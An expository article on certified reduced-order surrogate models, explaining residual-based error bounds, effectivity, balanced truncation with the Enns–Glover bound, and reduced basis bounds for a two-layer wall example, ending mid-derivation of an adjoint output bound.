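# Certified reduced-order surrogate models with rigorous a posteriori error bounds

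## What a reduced model is and what an error certificate says

A reduced-order model is a small system of equations that stands in for a large computer simulation. The simulation may have thousands or millions of unknowns, while the reduced-order model often has a few dozen, and a computer can solve it in a fraction of a second. With every answer, a *certified* reduced-order model also returns a mathematically proven upper bound on the difference between that answer and the full simulation's. Quarteroni, Rozza and Manzoni (2011), in *Certified reduced basis approximation for parametrized partial differential equations and applications*, trace this branch of numerical analysis to structural engineering in the late 1970s and list later uses in heat transfer, acoustics, elasticity, fluid flow and electromagnetism.

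### From an equation to a surrogate

As a model problem, Haasdonk (2017), in *Reduced Basis Methods for Parametrized Partial Differential Equations*, takes the "thermal block", a solid square made of smaller blocks that conduct heat differently. With four blocks there are four conductivities, $\mu=(\mu_1,\dots,\mu_4)$. Heat enters through the bottom edge at a fixed rate, none crosses the sides, and the top stays at temperature zero. The steady temperature $u$ then satisfies

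$$-\nabla\cdot\big(k(x;\mu)\,\nabla u(x)\big)=0,$$

where $k(x;\mu)$ is the conductivity of whichever block the point $x$ lies in. In words, as much heat leaves any small patch as enters it. This is a partial differential equation, since it relates the rates at which temperature changes in different directions, and it is parametrized because the user can vary $\mu$. The quantity of interest might be the average temperature along the bottom edge.

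A computer cannot store a temperature for every point. The finite element method therefore cuts the square into small triangles, assumes that the temperature varies linearly across each, and stores only the temperatures at the corners. The differential equation becomes a system of linear equations, $A(\mu)\,u=f$, with roughly one unknown per corner. Smaller triangles give a more accurate answer but a bigger matrix. This system is the full-order model, which the reduced basis literature also calls the "truth", even though it is itself an approximation.

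One solve is usually practical, but few users need only one. A designer looking for the best conductivities tries many candidates, and Dovelos (2026), in *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers*, describes design loops that run thousands of simulations unattended. A controller needs its answer before the next decision is due. Inference estimates conductivities from measured temperatures, often by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk through plausible parameter values that needs a model run at each step. *Fusion of heterogeneous data for robust degradation prognostics* (2025) treats surrogates as a necessity for this reason. According to *Interpretable and flexible non-intrusive reduced-order models using reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025), the full-order model makes design optimisation and uncertainty quantification infeasible for many engineering simulations.

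What makes a shortcut possible is that the solutions for different $\mu$ tend to resemble one another. Haasdonk has an example small enough to check by hand. Let $(1+\mu)\,u''=1$ on the interval from 0 to 1, with $u=1$ at both ends and $\mu$ anywhere between 0 and 1 (a loaded string whose tension is $1+\mu$, say). Solve it twice, at $\mu=0$ and at $\mu=1$, and call the two solutions $u_0$ and $u_1$. For every other $\mu$ the solution is

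$$u(\mu)=\Big(\tfrac{2}{1+\mu}-1\Big)u_0+\Big(2-\tfrac{2}{1+\mu}\Big)u_1 .$$

Combinations of two precomputed solutions, or snapshots, reproduce all the other solutions exactly. Real problems need more snapshots and the match is only approximate, but the method still searches for the answer among combinations of snapshots instead of among all possible temperature fields.

Nobody usually has a formula for the weights, so the governing equations have to supply them. Put the $N$ snapshots, or an orthonormal basis for their combinations, into the columns of a matrix $V$ and look for an answer of the form $Vc$. The full system $AVc=f$ now has far more equations than unknowns and in general no solution. Galerkin projection asks only that the mismatch $f-AVc$ be perpendicular to every column of $V$, which leaves

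$$V^{\mathsf T}AV\,c=V^{\mathsf T}f,$$

a system of $N$ equations in $N$ unknowns. For a square plate with a disc of different conductivity at its centre, *On the accuracy and efficiency of reduced order models* (2024) reports that four basis functions were enough to meet a tolerance of $10^{-5}$.

A reduced model takes time to build before it saves any. Quarteroni and colleagues give timings for air flowing through a partly heated duct, with the length of the heated wall and the relative strength of the flow as parameters. The finite element model had 5,433 unknowns and took 14.3 seconds per solve. The reduced model had 21 (plus 30 for an auxiliary problem that sharpens the output) and took 0.107 seconds, including the error bound. Building it took 362.8 seconds, which the faster solves made up for after 26 queries. The timings come from 2011 computers, so the ratio of 133 between the two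 solve times matters more than the seconds. Methods throughout the field divide the work in this way, into a slow offline stage done once and a fast online stage repeated for every query.

Projection needs access to $A$, which legacy or commercial code often doesn't provide. The alternative is to treat the simulation as a black box and fit a function to its inputs and outputs, by interpolation, by kriging (regression with Gaussian processes) or with a neural network. *A Goal-Oriented Adaptive Sampling Procedure for Projection-Based Reduced-Order Models with Hyperreduction* (2025) uses the common labels "intrusive" for projected models and "non-intrusive" for fitted ones. Usage varies between communities. Giacomini and Díez (2026), in *Surrogates for Physics-based and Data-driven Modelling of Parametric Systems*, reserve "reduced-order model" for models that solve the governing equations in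 a small space and use "surrogate" for the wider class. Some methods are hybrids, such as a neural network that predicts the weights $c$ for a basis of snapshots.

### Residual, error and bound in two unknowns

Two unknowns are enough to show how a certificate works and how it can disappoint. Let

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0.01\end{pmatrix},\qquad f=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0.01\end{pmatrix},$$

so that the solution is $u=(1,1)$. Suppose a surrogate returns $\hat u=(1,0)$. Galerkin projection onto the horizontal axis gives precisely this guess, so it is what a reduced model with one badly chosen basis vector would return. The error is $e=u-\hat u=(0,1)$, of length 1. Someone who has only the surrogate cannot compute it, because it involves $u$. The residual is what remains when the guess goes into the equations, $r=f-A\hat u=(0,\,0.01)$, of length 0.01. That takes only the guess and the equations,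 and it makes no difference whether the guess came from a projection, a neural network or a coin toss.

On its own, a small residual is very weak evidence that an approximate solution is accurate. A University of Colorado teaching page, *Example of an ill-conditioned linear system*, gives a system of five equations and an approximate solution that satisfies each of them to within 0.00001. The solution's fourth entry is 26.99, but the correct value is 7.56.

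The missing ingredient is how strongly $A$ can shrink an error on its way to becoming a residual. Multiplying the error by $A$ gives $Ae=Au-A\hat u=f-A\hat u=r$, so the residual is the error as seen through $A$. Write $\sigma_{\min}$ for the smallest singular value of $A$, the smallest factor by which $A$ changes the length of any vector. Then $\|r\|=\|Ae\|\ge\sigma_{\min}\|e\|$, and therefore

$$\|e\|\;\le\;\Delta:=\frac{\|r\|}{\sigma_{\min}} .$$

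This is the textbook estimate that *Error bounds for linear algebra, condition numbers, matrix norms, etc* writes with $\|A^{-1}\|$ in place of $1/\sigma_{\min}$. Here $\sigma_{\min}$ is the stability constant. For differential equations, a coercivity or inf-sup constant replaces it, but the argument still relates the error to the residual and then applies stability. In this example $\sigma_{\min}=0.01$, so the bound for the guess $(1,0)$ is $0.01/0.01=1$, which is exactly its error.

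Now try $(0.99,\,1)$, a much better guess. Its residual is $(0.01,\,0)$, again of length 0.01, so it gets the same bound. Its error is only 0.01. The ratio of bound to true error is the effectivity:

| Guess | Residual | Bound | True error | Effectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.99, 1) | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 100 |

Both bounds are valid, but the bound for $(0.99,\,1)$ is 100 times the actual error, and we can't tell this from the two numbers used to compute it. All the guesses with a residual of length 0.01 lie on a thin ellipse around $(1,1)$ that reaches 1 unit up and down but only 0.01 to either side. Because the bound uses the length of the residual but not its direction, it replaces this ellipse with the circle that encloses it.

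Computing the constant more accurately would not tighten the bound, since 0.01 is already exact. Zhang (2026) states in *Non-Intrusive Least-Squares Reduced Basis Methods* that, in general, the bound can overestimate the error by any factor up to the largest singular value divided by the smallest, which is 100 in this example. Zhang instead measures the error by the size of $Ae$, where $A$ is now the differential operator itself, so the error equals the size of the residual and no constant is needed. However, $(1,0)$ and $(0.99,1)$ are equally good by this measure, and a user who wants to bound the length of $e$ itself still has to divide by 0.01.

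For the thermal block, in the norm Haasdonk uses, the stability constant is the smallest conductivity, and the effectivity is at most the largest conductivity divided by the smallest. If one region of the block conducts 100 times worse than another, this limit is 100, the same as the worst case for the two-unknown system.

### Three demands on a certificate

Quarteroni and colleagues require an error bound to be rigorous, reasonably sharp and efficient. A rigorous bound is valid for every parameter value in the permitted range and every size of reduced basis. Sharpness matters because an overly pessimistic bound leads to needlessly large reduced models or needless safety margins in the engineer's design. A bound is efficient if the work of computing it online does not depend on the size of the full-order model, since that dependence would defeat the purpose of the reduction.

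Each of these demands is easy to meet alone. Solving the full-order model and subtracting gives the exact error but requires the full computation, while declaring the error to be below some enormous number takes almost no computation but is useless. The demands conflict most often over the stability constant, which is a property of the full-order matrix and changes with $\mu$. Computing it for each query would take too long, so methods use a lower bound, which must never exceed the true constant. In the two-unknown example, if we can prove only that $\sigma_{\min}\ge0.005$, the error bound for $(1,0)$ doubles to 2, which is looser but still valid. An overestimate of 0.02 would give 0.5 for a guess whose error is 1. The result would then be an error *indicator*, which Quarteroni and colleagues accept for deciding which snapshots to compute but not as a guarantee. For some problems, the constant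 is easier to obtain. In *Data-driven reduced-order models for the radiative transfer equation* (2026), it follows directly from the material's scattering and total coefficients, so the residual bound needs no eigenvalue computation.

All of these bounds are a posteriori, meaning that they are computed from the surrogate's output. An a priori bound is available before any query. Haasdonk derives one for reduced basis methods. If every permitted $\mu$ lies within a distance $h$ of some snapshot's parameter value, and solutions change by at most $L$ per unit of change in $\mu$, then the error never exceeds $2Lh$. This proves that the method converges, but Haasdonk calls the rate "of no practical use". Halving the bound requires halving $h$, which for a block with four parameters takes about sixteen times as many snapshots, whereas the observed errors fall exponentially as the basis grows. A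 priori results for neural operators (networks that map an input function to a solution function) have a similar limitation. As Dovelos notes, they bound how large a network must be to reach a given accuracy, but not the error of any particular prediction.

### Which error the certificate covers

Between a real piece of metal and a reduced model's answer there are three approximations. Someone writes down equations for the metal and leaves things out, perhaps radiation from the surface or imperfect contact between the blocks. Someone then replaces the equations with a finite system. Finally the reduced basis replaces the finite system with a tiny one. The errors add up, at worst:

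$$\text{total error}\;\le\;\text{modelling error}+\text{discretisation error}+\text{reduction error}.$$

The usual certificate bounds only the reduction error. Quarteroni and colleagues state that the reduced basis approximates a given finite element model, not the exact solution of the equations. Haasdonk defends this practice because the amount of online computation does not depend on how fine the full-order model is, so that model can be very fine, and because the reduction error dominates in practice. Both reasons are reasonable, though the second is an observation about typical problems, not part of the proof. Later methods, including Zhang's, also bound the discretisation error.

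An error certificate does not cover modelling error, because no computation on the equations can detect that they are the wrong equations. Giacomini and Díez class modelling error under validation and numerical error under verification. In a test by Dovelos, one changed line in a correct solver for an electrode in heart tissue made the top boundary insulating when it should have been grounded. The computed impedance changed by about 0.2%, and the solver still converged as the grid became finer. For a reduced model built on that solver, the usual certificate would bound the distance to the wrong answer. Dovelos's checker caught the bug because it compares a solver's output with a separate written specification of the physics, but its guarantee also concerns the model as specified.

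### Certificate and test error

The usual way to judge a surrogate is to compare it with held-out full-order solutions and report the average or largest error. This needs no theory and works for any black box. However, each test point requires a full-order solve, and *A reduced basis method for parabolic PDEs* (2026) reports that the computation needed for true errors limited the size of its validation set. More seriously, the error is measured only at the test points, so applying it to a new query assumes that the query resembles them.

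Dovelos compared certified intervals with 90% conformal intervals for neural-network surrogates that predict the weights of a reduced basis. Conformal prediction sets the width of its intervals from errors on held-out cases, so that they contain the true value 90% of the time on average, provided new cases come from the same distribution. Inside the training range, the certified intervals were at most 0.0021% wide. Outside it, the conformal intervals contained the true value in none of 14 tests, while the certified intervals remained valid but widened to between 0.3% and 25%. An interval of 25% may be too wide for a designer to use, but its width shows how uncertain the prediction is.

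Test errors still have some advantages over certificates. When the held-back data come from a laboratory instead of a solver, the test compares the reduced model with the physical object, which no certificate does. A test would also have shown that the guess $(0.99,\,1)$ was good. Numerical analysts also use test runs to find out how loose their proven bounds are. Haasdonk compared the bound with the true error for a thermal block of four sub-blocks, using a basis of five snapshots and varying one conductivity. The bound stayed above the error throughout, by a factor of order 10.

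## 1978 to 1984: the first reduced models, and a guaranteed bound for linear control systems

### Reduced bases in structural analysis

Structural engineers used reduced models for years before anyone could bound their errors. Noor and Lowder (1975), in *Approximate Reanalysis Techniques with Substructuring*, described a "reduced basis method" for design work. When a designer modified a structure, the method approximated the new displacements by combining a few sensitivity vectors, one for each design variable, that give the displacements' response to a change in that variable.

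Reduced models could save more computation on nonlinear problems. A heavily loaded panel changes stiffness as it bends, so the engineer has to raise the load in steps and solve the full equations several times at each step. Almroth, Stern and Brogan (1978) and Noor and Peters (1980) instead projected those equations onto a few global shapes.

Noor, Balch and Shibut (1983), in *Reduction Methods for Nonlinear Steady-State Thermal Analysis*, applied the technique to heat flow. They built the basis from successive derivatives of the temperature field with respect to the load, computed at zero load, rather than from solutions at several loads. This required factorising only one large matrix. Galerkin projection uses the equations to calculate the weights for combining these vectors, whereas a Taylor series combines the same vectors with weights fixed in advance. On a square plate whose conductivity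 varied with temperature, the Taylor series stopped converging at an edge temperature of about 240 K. The reduced model with eight derivatives was still mostly accurate above that temperature, except close to the edges.

To check an answer, they computed a weighted length of its residual. This length fell with the true error as the basis grew, but its magnitude was "problem dependent", so they could not recommend a tolerance for general use. They had no stability constant to turn the residual into an error. Their alternative was to use the reduced answer as a starting guess for the full model, take one step of Newton's method and see how far the answer moved. That step requires solving a system with the full matrix, and a small movement suggests, but doesn't prove, that the error is small.

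In practice they relied on comparison with the full solution. For a segment of the Space Shuttle's wing with 272 unknown temperatures, the derivatives alone were not accurate enough, and they had to add a vector representing a uniform temperature rise. They could discover this because the model was small enough to solve in full. Across their examples, computing time fell by only a factor of two to three, because building the basis and the reduced equations took so much of the time.

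Error theory followed slowly. *Estimation of the error in the reduced basis method solution*, a paper on nonlinear equations, appeared in 1985. In 2005, Grepl and Patera wrote in *A posteriori error bounds for reduced-basis approximations* that, apart from some recent work, a posteriori error estimation for reduced bases had received "very little attention".

### Balanced truncation

Control engineers had a proven bound by 1984, for a narrower class of models. Their full-order model has the form

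$$\dot x(t)=A\,x(t)+B\,u(t),\qquad y(t)=C\,x(t),$$

where $x$ lists the $n$ internal states, $u$ is the input and $y$ the output. As an example, Voigt (2019), in *Model Reduction*, uses a beam with a heater at one end and the other end held at temperature zero. The states are the temperatures at 1,000 points, the input is the heat flux, and the output is the average temperature. A reduced model only has to reproduce the response of $y$ to $u$, so it can neglect any state that the input barely affects or that barely affects the output.

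Identifying those states takes some care, because a state may be hard to excite but have a large effect on the output once excited. Changing a state's units also changes how large it looks. Balanced truncation deals with both problems by measuring how easily each state is excited and how strongly it affects the output, then choosing coordinates in which the two measures agree.

**The Gramians.** Assume that $A$ is stable, so that the state decays to zero when the input is off. The controllability and observability Gramians are the matrices

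$$P=\int_0^\infty e^{At}BB^{\mathsf T}e^{A^{\mathsf T}t}\,dt,\qquad Q=\int_0^\infty e^{A^{\mathsf T}t}C^{\mathsf T}C\,e^{At}\,dt .$$

Let the energy of a signal be the integral of its square over time. Driving the system from rest to a state $x$ takes an input energy of at least $x^{\mathsf T}P^{-1}x$. If the input is then switched off, the output that follows has energy $x^{\mathsf T}Qx$. Nobody has to evaluate the integrals, since $P$ and $Q$ solve two linear matrix equations, the Lyapunov equations:

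$$AP+PA^{\mathsf T}=-BB^{\mathsf T},\qquad A^{\mathsf T}Q+QA=-C^{\mathsf T}C .$$

For a system with a single state, $\dot x=-ax+bu$ and $y=cx$, the controllability Gramian is $P=b^2/2a$ and the observability Gramian is $Q=c^2/2a$. Measuring $x$ in millimetres instead of metres multiplies $P$ by a million and divides $Q$ by a million, so their product stays the same.

In general, the **Hankel singular values** are the square roots of the eigenvalues of $PQ$, written $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots\ge\sigma_n$, and no change of coordinates affects them. They are named after the Hankel operator, which Stanford University's *Hankel Operators and Model Reduction* (2001) defines as the map from inputs before time zero to outputs after it. If an input of unit energy stops at time zero, the output after time zero has energy at most $\sigma_1^2$. For the single state, $\sigma=|bc|/2a$.

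The next step, balancing, is to find coordinates in which both Gramians equal the same diagonal matrix $\Sigma$, whose diagonal entries $\sigma_i$ are the Hankel singular values. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, do this by factoring $Q=R^{\mathsf T}R$, diagonalising $RPR^{\mathsf T}=U\Sigma^2U^{\mathsf T}$ and setting $T=R^{-1}U\Sigma^{1/2}$. Writing $x=T\hat x$ turns the system's matrices into $T^{-1}AT$, $T^{-1}B$ and $CT$. Reaching the $i$-th new state at size 1 takes energy $1/\sigma_i$, and releasing it produces output energy $\sigma_i$, so states that are hard to reach are now also hard to observe.

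**Truncation.** Keep the first $r$ balanced states and delete the rows and columns of the others:

$$\dot x_r=A_{11}x_r+B_1u,\qquad y_r=C_1x_r .$$

Moore (1981), in *Principal component analysis in linear systems*, proposed truncating the model in new coordinates as a first step in model reduction. Existing theory could remove states that were exactly unreachable or exactly invisible in the output, but an arbitrarily small change in the model could alter the number of such states. Moore's coordinates instead rank the states by how reachable and how visible in the output they are. Dahleh and colleagues prove that the truncated model is stable whenever the kept and discarded parts have no Hankel singular value in common.

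Voigt reduces the beam model from 1,000 states to 3, and its outputs for various inputs remain almost the same as the full model's. The three retained values, calculated from the reduced matrices, are about 0.26, 0.005 and 0.0003, so keeping only the first state would lose very little.

### Twice the sum of the discarded values

Enns and Glover both published the error bound in 1984. If the two models start at rest and receive the same input, then

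$$\|y-y_r\|\;\le\;2\,(\sigma_{r+1}+\dots+\sigma_n)\,\|u\| ,$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the square root of the energy. The one-state system shows where the factor 2 comes from. A constant input $u$ eventually produces the output $(bc/a)\,u$, which is $2\sigma u$ up to sign. Deleting the state leaves no output, so the error is $2\sigma$ per unit of input.

For larger systems, proofs commonly remove the Hankel singular values one at a time, an idea that *Type II balanced truncation for deterministic bilinear control systems* (2017) also uses. Start with the smallest, $\sigma$. In balanced coordinates let $x_1$ be the states we keep and $x_2$ the one we drop. Put $z=(x_1-x_r,\;x_2)$ and $w=(x_1+x_r,\;x_2)$, and define

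$$V=z^{\mathsf T}\Sigma z+\sigma^2\,w^{\mathsf T}\Sigma^{-1}w .$$

The first term is an output energy and the second is $\sigma^2$ times an input energy. Differentiate $V$ in time and substitute the two Lyapunov equations. The awkward terms containing $x_2$ cancel, and what remains is

$$\frac{dV}{dt}\;\le\;4\sigma^2|u|^2-|y-y_r|^2 .$$

Both models start at rest, so $V$ starts at zero, and it is never negative. Integrating over time therefore gives $\|y-y_r\|\le2\sigma\|u\|$. The smaller model is also balanced and keeps the remaining Hankel singular values, so the same argument applies when the next value is removed. The errors from these steps add up to at most the stated sum. If a value occurs several times, one step removes all its copies, so it appears only once in the bound.

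Suppose a system has Hankel singular values 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and we keep two states. For any input of unit energy, the output error then has size at most $2\times(0.01+0.001)=0.022$. The full system's largest gain (output size per unit of input size) is at least $\sigma_1=1$, so the error is at most 2.2% of that gain. However, the bound limits the error accumulated over time, not its height at any moment, so a short spike could exceed 0.022.

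Reiter, Embree and Gugercin (2020), in *On the balanced truncation error bound and sign parameters from arrowhead realizations*, built a four-state system whose values are ten times these and computed its true worst-case errors:

| States kept | Bound | Largest error per unit of input |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.22 | 1.78 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The bound is exact in two of the three cases. In a system with one input and one output, each Hankel singular value carries a sign, and the error for a constant input is twice the *signed* sum of the discarded values. With two or three states kept, all the discarded signs agree, so the error reaches the bound. With one state kept, the signs differ and the contributions partly cancel, giving $2\times(1-0.1-0.01)=1.78$. Opmeer and Reis (2014), in *A lower bound for the balanced truncation error for MIMO systems*, found that for a class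 of systems with several inputs, the true error is at least the bound (with repeated values counted each time) divided by the number of inputs.

A tight error bound does not show whether another model of the same size would be better. Glover (1989) notes in *A Tutorial on Hankel-Norm Approximations* that nobody had shown balanced truncation to be optimal in any sense. In the example, no two-state model can have a worst-case error below the third value, 0.01, so the error from balanced truncation is at most 2.2 times the smallest possible. In 1984, Glover had found a different reduction method, which minimises the error in the Hankel operator. If a suitable constant multiple of the input is added to the output, this method's worst-case error is guaranteed to be no more than the sum of the discarded values, without the factor of 2, which is 0.011 here.

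### What the bound assumes

The proof uses each assumption. Linearity lets the equations for the full and reduced models combine into equations for $z$ and $w$. A fixed, stable $A$ ensures that the Gramians exist; for an unstable system, the integrals that define them generally diverge. The zero initial state makes $V$ start at zero. A nonzero initial state adds a separate error, which *Order-Reduction Abstractions for Safety Verification of High-Dimensional Linear Systems* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2016) bounds separately to verify safety.

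Most engineering simulations fail at least one of these conditions. The four heat problems that Noor and colleagues solved were all nonlinear because conductivity varied with temperature. Fluid flow at ordinary speeds is nonlinear too. An engineer can often linearise such a model around a steady state, but the bound then limits the reduced model's error relative to the linearised model, not the original. Extensions exist for particular kinds of nonlinearity. The 2017 paper on Type II truncation treats systems in which the input multiplies the state, and *Tree-based solution representations for quadratic bilinear systems* (2026) analyses the error for systems that also contain products of states.

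Parameters cause a different difficulty. In the thermal block, each choice of conductivities gives a new matrix $A(\mu)$. If the heating varied in time, the Gramians and Hankel singular values would also change with $\mu$, and repeating the reduction for each $\mu$ would mean computing with full-size matrices for every query. Grepl and Patera list balanced truncation among the methods that, with rare exceptions, handle neither varying parameters nor a posteriori error estimation.

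Even when a system satisfies the theorem, its size can make the exact Gramians impractical to compute. They are generally full matrices, so with 100,000 states each has ten billion entries and takes about 80 gigabytes to store. *Data-driven stabilization of an oscillating flow with LTI controllers* (2024) states that Moore's algorithm is not applicable to flow models of this size. Engineers then use approximate Gramians, and *Quality of Approximate Balanced Truncation* (2024) studies the resulting models. Because the theorem concerns exact Gramians, twice the sum of the approximate discarded values is only an error indicator, not a guaranteed bound, without further analysis.

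The original bound remains practical for controllers, which are usually much smaller than the systems they control. The flow-control study uses it to reduce controllers with around ten states. *The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models* (2025) applies balanced truncation to neural networks whose layers contain linear systems of the same form.

### One bound for all inputs

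The Enns–Glover bound is a priori. Once the Hankel singular values are known, one number covers every possible input, and checking a new input requires only its energy. An engineer can therefore start from the largest tolerable error and choose how many states to keep, as *A Balanced Truncation Primer* recommends. The bound is especially useful inside a feedback loop, where the input depends on earlier outputs and nobody can list the possible inputs beforehand.

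This bound is the same for easy and hard inputs. In the four-state example with two states kept, a constant input produces the full error of 0.22 per unit. A very rapid oscillation barely moves the output of either model, so its error is close to zero, but the bound is still 0.22 per unit. A residual bound depends on the particular answer and can shrink when that answer is good, but someone has to compute it for every query and cannot know beforehand whether it will meet the tolerance.

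Haasdonk's a priori bound $2Lh$ also covers all queries at once, but it is far too loose to use. The bound for linear control systems avoids this problem because the output depends linearly on the input $u$, so doubling $u$ doubles the error, and adding two inputs adds their errors. A bound computed from the eigenvalues of one $n\times n$ matrix can therefore cover infinitely many inputs. Solutions generally depend nonlinearly on a parameter, even when the equations are linear in the unknowns. In the loaded-string example, the weights on the two snapshots contain $2/(1+\mu)$, so the solution at the average of two parameter values is not the average of their solutions, and no comparable matrix covers all values of $\mu$.

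## 2000 to 2008: the residual bound for linear steady problems

When the solution depends nonlinearly on a parameter, the practical alternative to one bound for all queries is to compute a new bound for each query. Anthony Patera's group at MIT and Yvon Maday in Paris developed such a bound in a series of papers beginning in 2000. *Reliable Real-Time Solution of Parametrized Partial Differential Equations* (Prud'homme, Rovas and colleagues, 2002) reviews the early version, and *Reduced Basis Approximation and a Posteriori Error Estimation* (Rozza, Huynh and Patera, 2008) reviews the mature version.

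Some papers in the early 1980s discussed estimating the error of a reduced basis. According to Rozza and colleagues, those estimates were neither efficient nor rigorous for partial differential equations, because they took too much computation, measured the residual in the wrong norm and did not account for stability. The newer method deals with all of these problems, at first only for linear, steady and coercive (defined below) equations, which include those for heat conduction and elasticity.

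### The weak form of a two-layer wall

Suppose a wall has two layers, each of thickness 1. The left layer has conductivity 1 and the right layer has conductivity $m$. One unit of heat flux enters through the left face, and the right face stays at temperature zero. In the steady state the same flux crosses both layers, so the temperature falls by 1 across the left layer and by $1/m$ across the right. The output we want is the temperature of the left face, which is $1+1/m$.

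The reduced basis method starts from the weak form of the equation. Let $x$ run from 0 at the left face to 2 at the right. Multiply $-(ku')'=0$ by any function $v$ that vanishes at the right face, then integrate by parts:

$$\int_0^1 u'v'\,dx+m\int_1^2 u'v'\,dx=v(0)\qquad\text{for every such }v .$$

Other problems in the class have the same structure, $a(u,v;\mu)=f(v)$ for every $v$, where $a$ is linear in each of $u$ and $v$, and $f$ describes the load. The finite element method imposes this condition only for functions $v$ that are linear on each element. For the wall, two elements are enough, one per layer, because the exact temperature varies linearly within each layer. The full-order model then has two unknowns, the temperatures at $x=0$ and $x=1$, and no discretisation error.

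Galerkin projection imposes the condition on a still smaller set, the combinations of snapshots. Suppose we have only one snapshot, taken at $m=1$. It is the straight line $\zeta=2-x$, so the reduced model looks for an answer $u_N=c\,\zeta$. Setting $v=\zeta$ gives $c\,(1+m)=2$, so $c=2/(1+m)$ and the predicted left temperature is

$$s_N=\frac{4}{1+m}.$$

For a symmetric problem such as this one, the projection gives the multiple of the snapshot with the smallest error $e=u-u_N$ in the energy norm, $\sqrt{a(e,e;\mu)}$. With many snapshots, it gives the best combination in the same norm. Even the best approximation can be poor. At $m=0.1$, the true temperature falls ten times as steeply in the right layer as in the left, which no multiple of a single straight line can reproduce.

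### Dividing the residual by the coercivity constant

In the weak form, the residual assigns a number to each $v$:

$$r(v;\mu)=f(v)-a(u_N,v;\mu)=a(e,v;\mu).$$

The second equality holds because $f(v)=a(u,v;\mu)$. It is the counterpart of $r=Ae$ for matrices.

Turning this into a bound requires a way to measure size. If we use ordinary vector length, the bound can overestimate the error by up to the ratio of the matrix's largest to smallest singular value. For a finite element matrix, this ratio grows without limit as the elements shrink, so refining the grid could make the bound looser. Rozza and colleagues therefore insist on a norm that suits the differential equation and remains stable under refinement. A common choice is the energy norm at a fixed reference parameter $\bar\mu$, defined by $\|w\|_X^2=a(w,w;\bar\mu)$. For the wall with $\bar\mu=1$, $\|w\|_X^2$ is the integral of $(w')^2$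 over both layers.

The corresponding measure of the residual is its dual norm $\|r\|$, the largest value of $r(v)/\|v\|_X$ over all nonzero $v$. It can be computed by finding the function $\hat e$ that satisfies $(\hat e,v)_X=r(v)$ for all $v$, where $(\cdot,\cdot)_X$ is the inner product that induces the norm $\|\cdot\|_X$. This function is the Riesz representation of the residual, and $\|\hat e\|_X=\|r\|$.

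Two constants relate this fixed norm to the energy at the current parameter:

$$\alpha(\mu)=\min_w\frac{a(w,w;\mu)}{\|w\|_X^2},\qquad \gamma(\mu)=\max_{w,v}\frac{a(w,v;\mu)}{\|w\|_X\|v\|_X}.$$

The first is the coercivity constant $\alpha$, and a problem is coercive if $\alpha>0$. The second is the continuity constant $\gamma$. For the wall, $\alpha=\min(1,m)$ and $\gamma=\max(1,m)$.

The proof of the bound takes one line. By the definitions of $\alpha$, the residual and the dual norm,

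$$\alpha\,\|e\|_X^2\le a(e,e;\mu)=r(e)\le\|r\|\,\|e\|_X .$$

Dividing by $\alpha\|e\|_X$ bounds the error by $\|r\|/\alpha$. Replacing $\alpha$ by a cheaper lower bound $\alpha_{LB}$ can only enlarge the result:

$$\|e\|_X\le\Delta:=\frac{\|r\|}{\alpha_{LB}} .$$

The error-residual equation also limits how far $\Delta$ can overestimate the error. Setting $v=\hat e$ gives $\|r\|^2=a(e,\hat e;\mu)\le\gamma\,\|e\|_X\|r\|$, so $\|r\|\le\gamma\|e\|_X$. The effectivity $\Delta/\|e\|_X$ lies between 1 and $\gamma/\alpha_{LB}$. This upper limit does not depend on the number of snapshots, so $\Delta$ shrinks to zero along with the error as the basis grows.

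### Bounds on the output

An engineer usually wants one number, such as the left temperature, and not a whole temperature field. In the wall, the output $u(0)$ is the load applied to the solution, $s=f(u)$. Outputs of this type are called compliant when $a$ is also symmetric, and they have a useful property. Galerkin projection makes the residual vanish on every basis function, so $a(e,u_N;\mu)=r(u_N)=0$. It follows that

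$$s-s_N=f(e)=a(u,e;\mu)=a(e,e;\mu).$$

The output error is the *square* of the energy error, so a relative energy error of 1% leaves a relative output error of only about 0.01%. It also can't be negative, which means that the reduced model always underestimates a compliant output. Combining this with the earlier inequalities gives

$$0\le s-s_N\le\Delta_s:=\frac{\|r\|^2}{\alpha_{LB}},$$

again with an effectivity of at most $\gamma/\alpha_{LB}$.

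For the wall, replacing $v(0)$ by minus the integral of $v'$ turns the residual into an integral over each layer, and

$$\|r\|^2=(1-c)^2+(1-mc)^2=2\left(\frac{m-1}{m+1}\right)^2 .$$

Dividing by $\min(1,m)$ gives the output bound:

| $m$ | Exact output | Reduced model | True error | Bound | Effectivity | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.333 | 0.167 | 0.222 | 1.33 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 3.636 | 7.36 | 13.4 | 1.82 | 10 |

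At $m=2$ the left temperature must lie between 1.333 and 1.556. At $m=0.1$ the interval runs from 3.6 to 17.0, which is too wide to be useful, mostly because the reduced model's answer is wrong by a factor of three. The effectivity is $2\max(1,m)/(1+m)$ for every $m$ other than 1, so it stays below 2, even though its theoretical upper bound grows without limit as the two conductivities become more unequal. A second snapshot at any other $m$ would make the reduced model exact and the bound zero, because every solution is a combination of two such snapshots.

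**Other outputs.** If the output is instead the temperature at the joint between the layers, $\ell(u)=u(1)$, the squared effect no longer applies, because the load acts on the left face. We can still bound the output error by multiplying $\Delta$ by the largest value of $\ell(v)/\|v\|_X$. At $m=2$ the reduced model gives 0.667 for a true value of 0.5, and the error bound is 0.471. This bound shrinks only in proportion to the field error. When the output functional is close to the load functional, the true output error shrinks almost as the square of the field error, and Rozza and colleagues show that the effectivity then tends to infinity as the basis improves.

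The remedy is to solve a second problem, the adjoint, which describes how sensitive the output is to a disturbance at each point. Its solution $\psi$ satisfies $a(v,\psi;\mu)=\ell(v)$ for every $v$. The output error then equals $\ell(e)=a(e,\psi;\mu)=r(\psi)$. We don't have $\psi$, but a second reduced model can supply an approximation $\psi_N$, and adding $r(\psi_N)$ to the output removes most of the error. What remains is $r(\psi-\psi_N)$, so

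$$\big|s-\ell(u_N)-r(\psi_N)\big|\le\frac{\|r\|\,\|r_{\mathrm{adj}}\|}{\alpha_{LB}},$$

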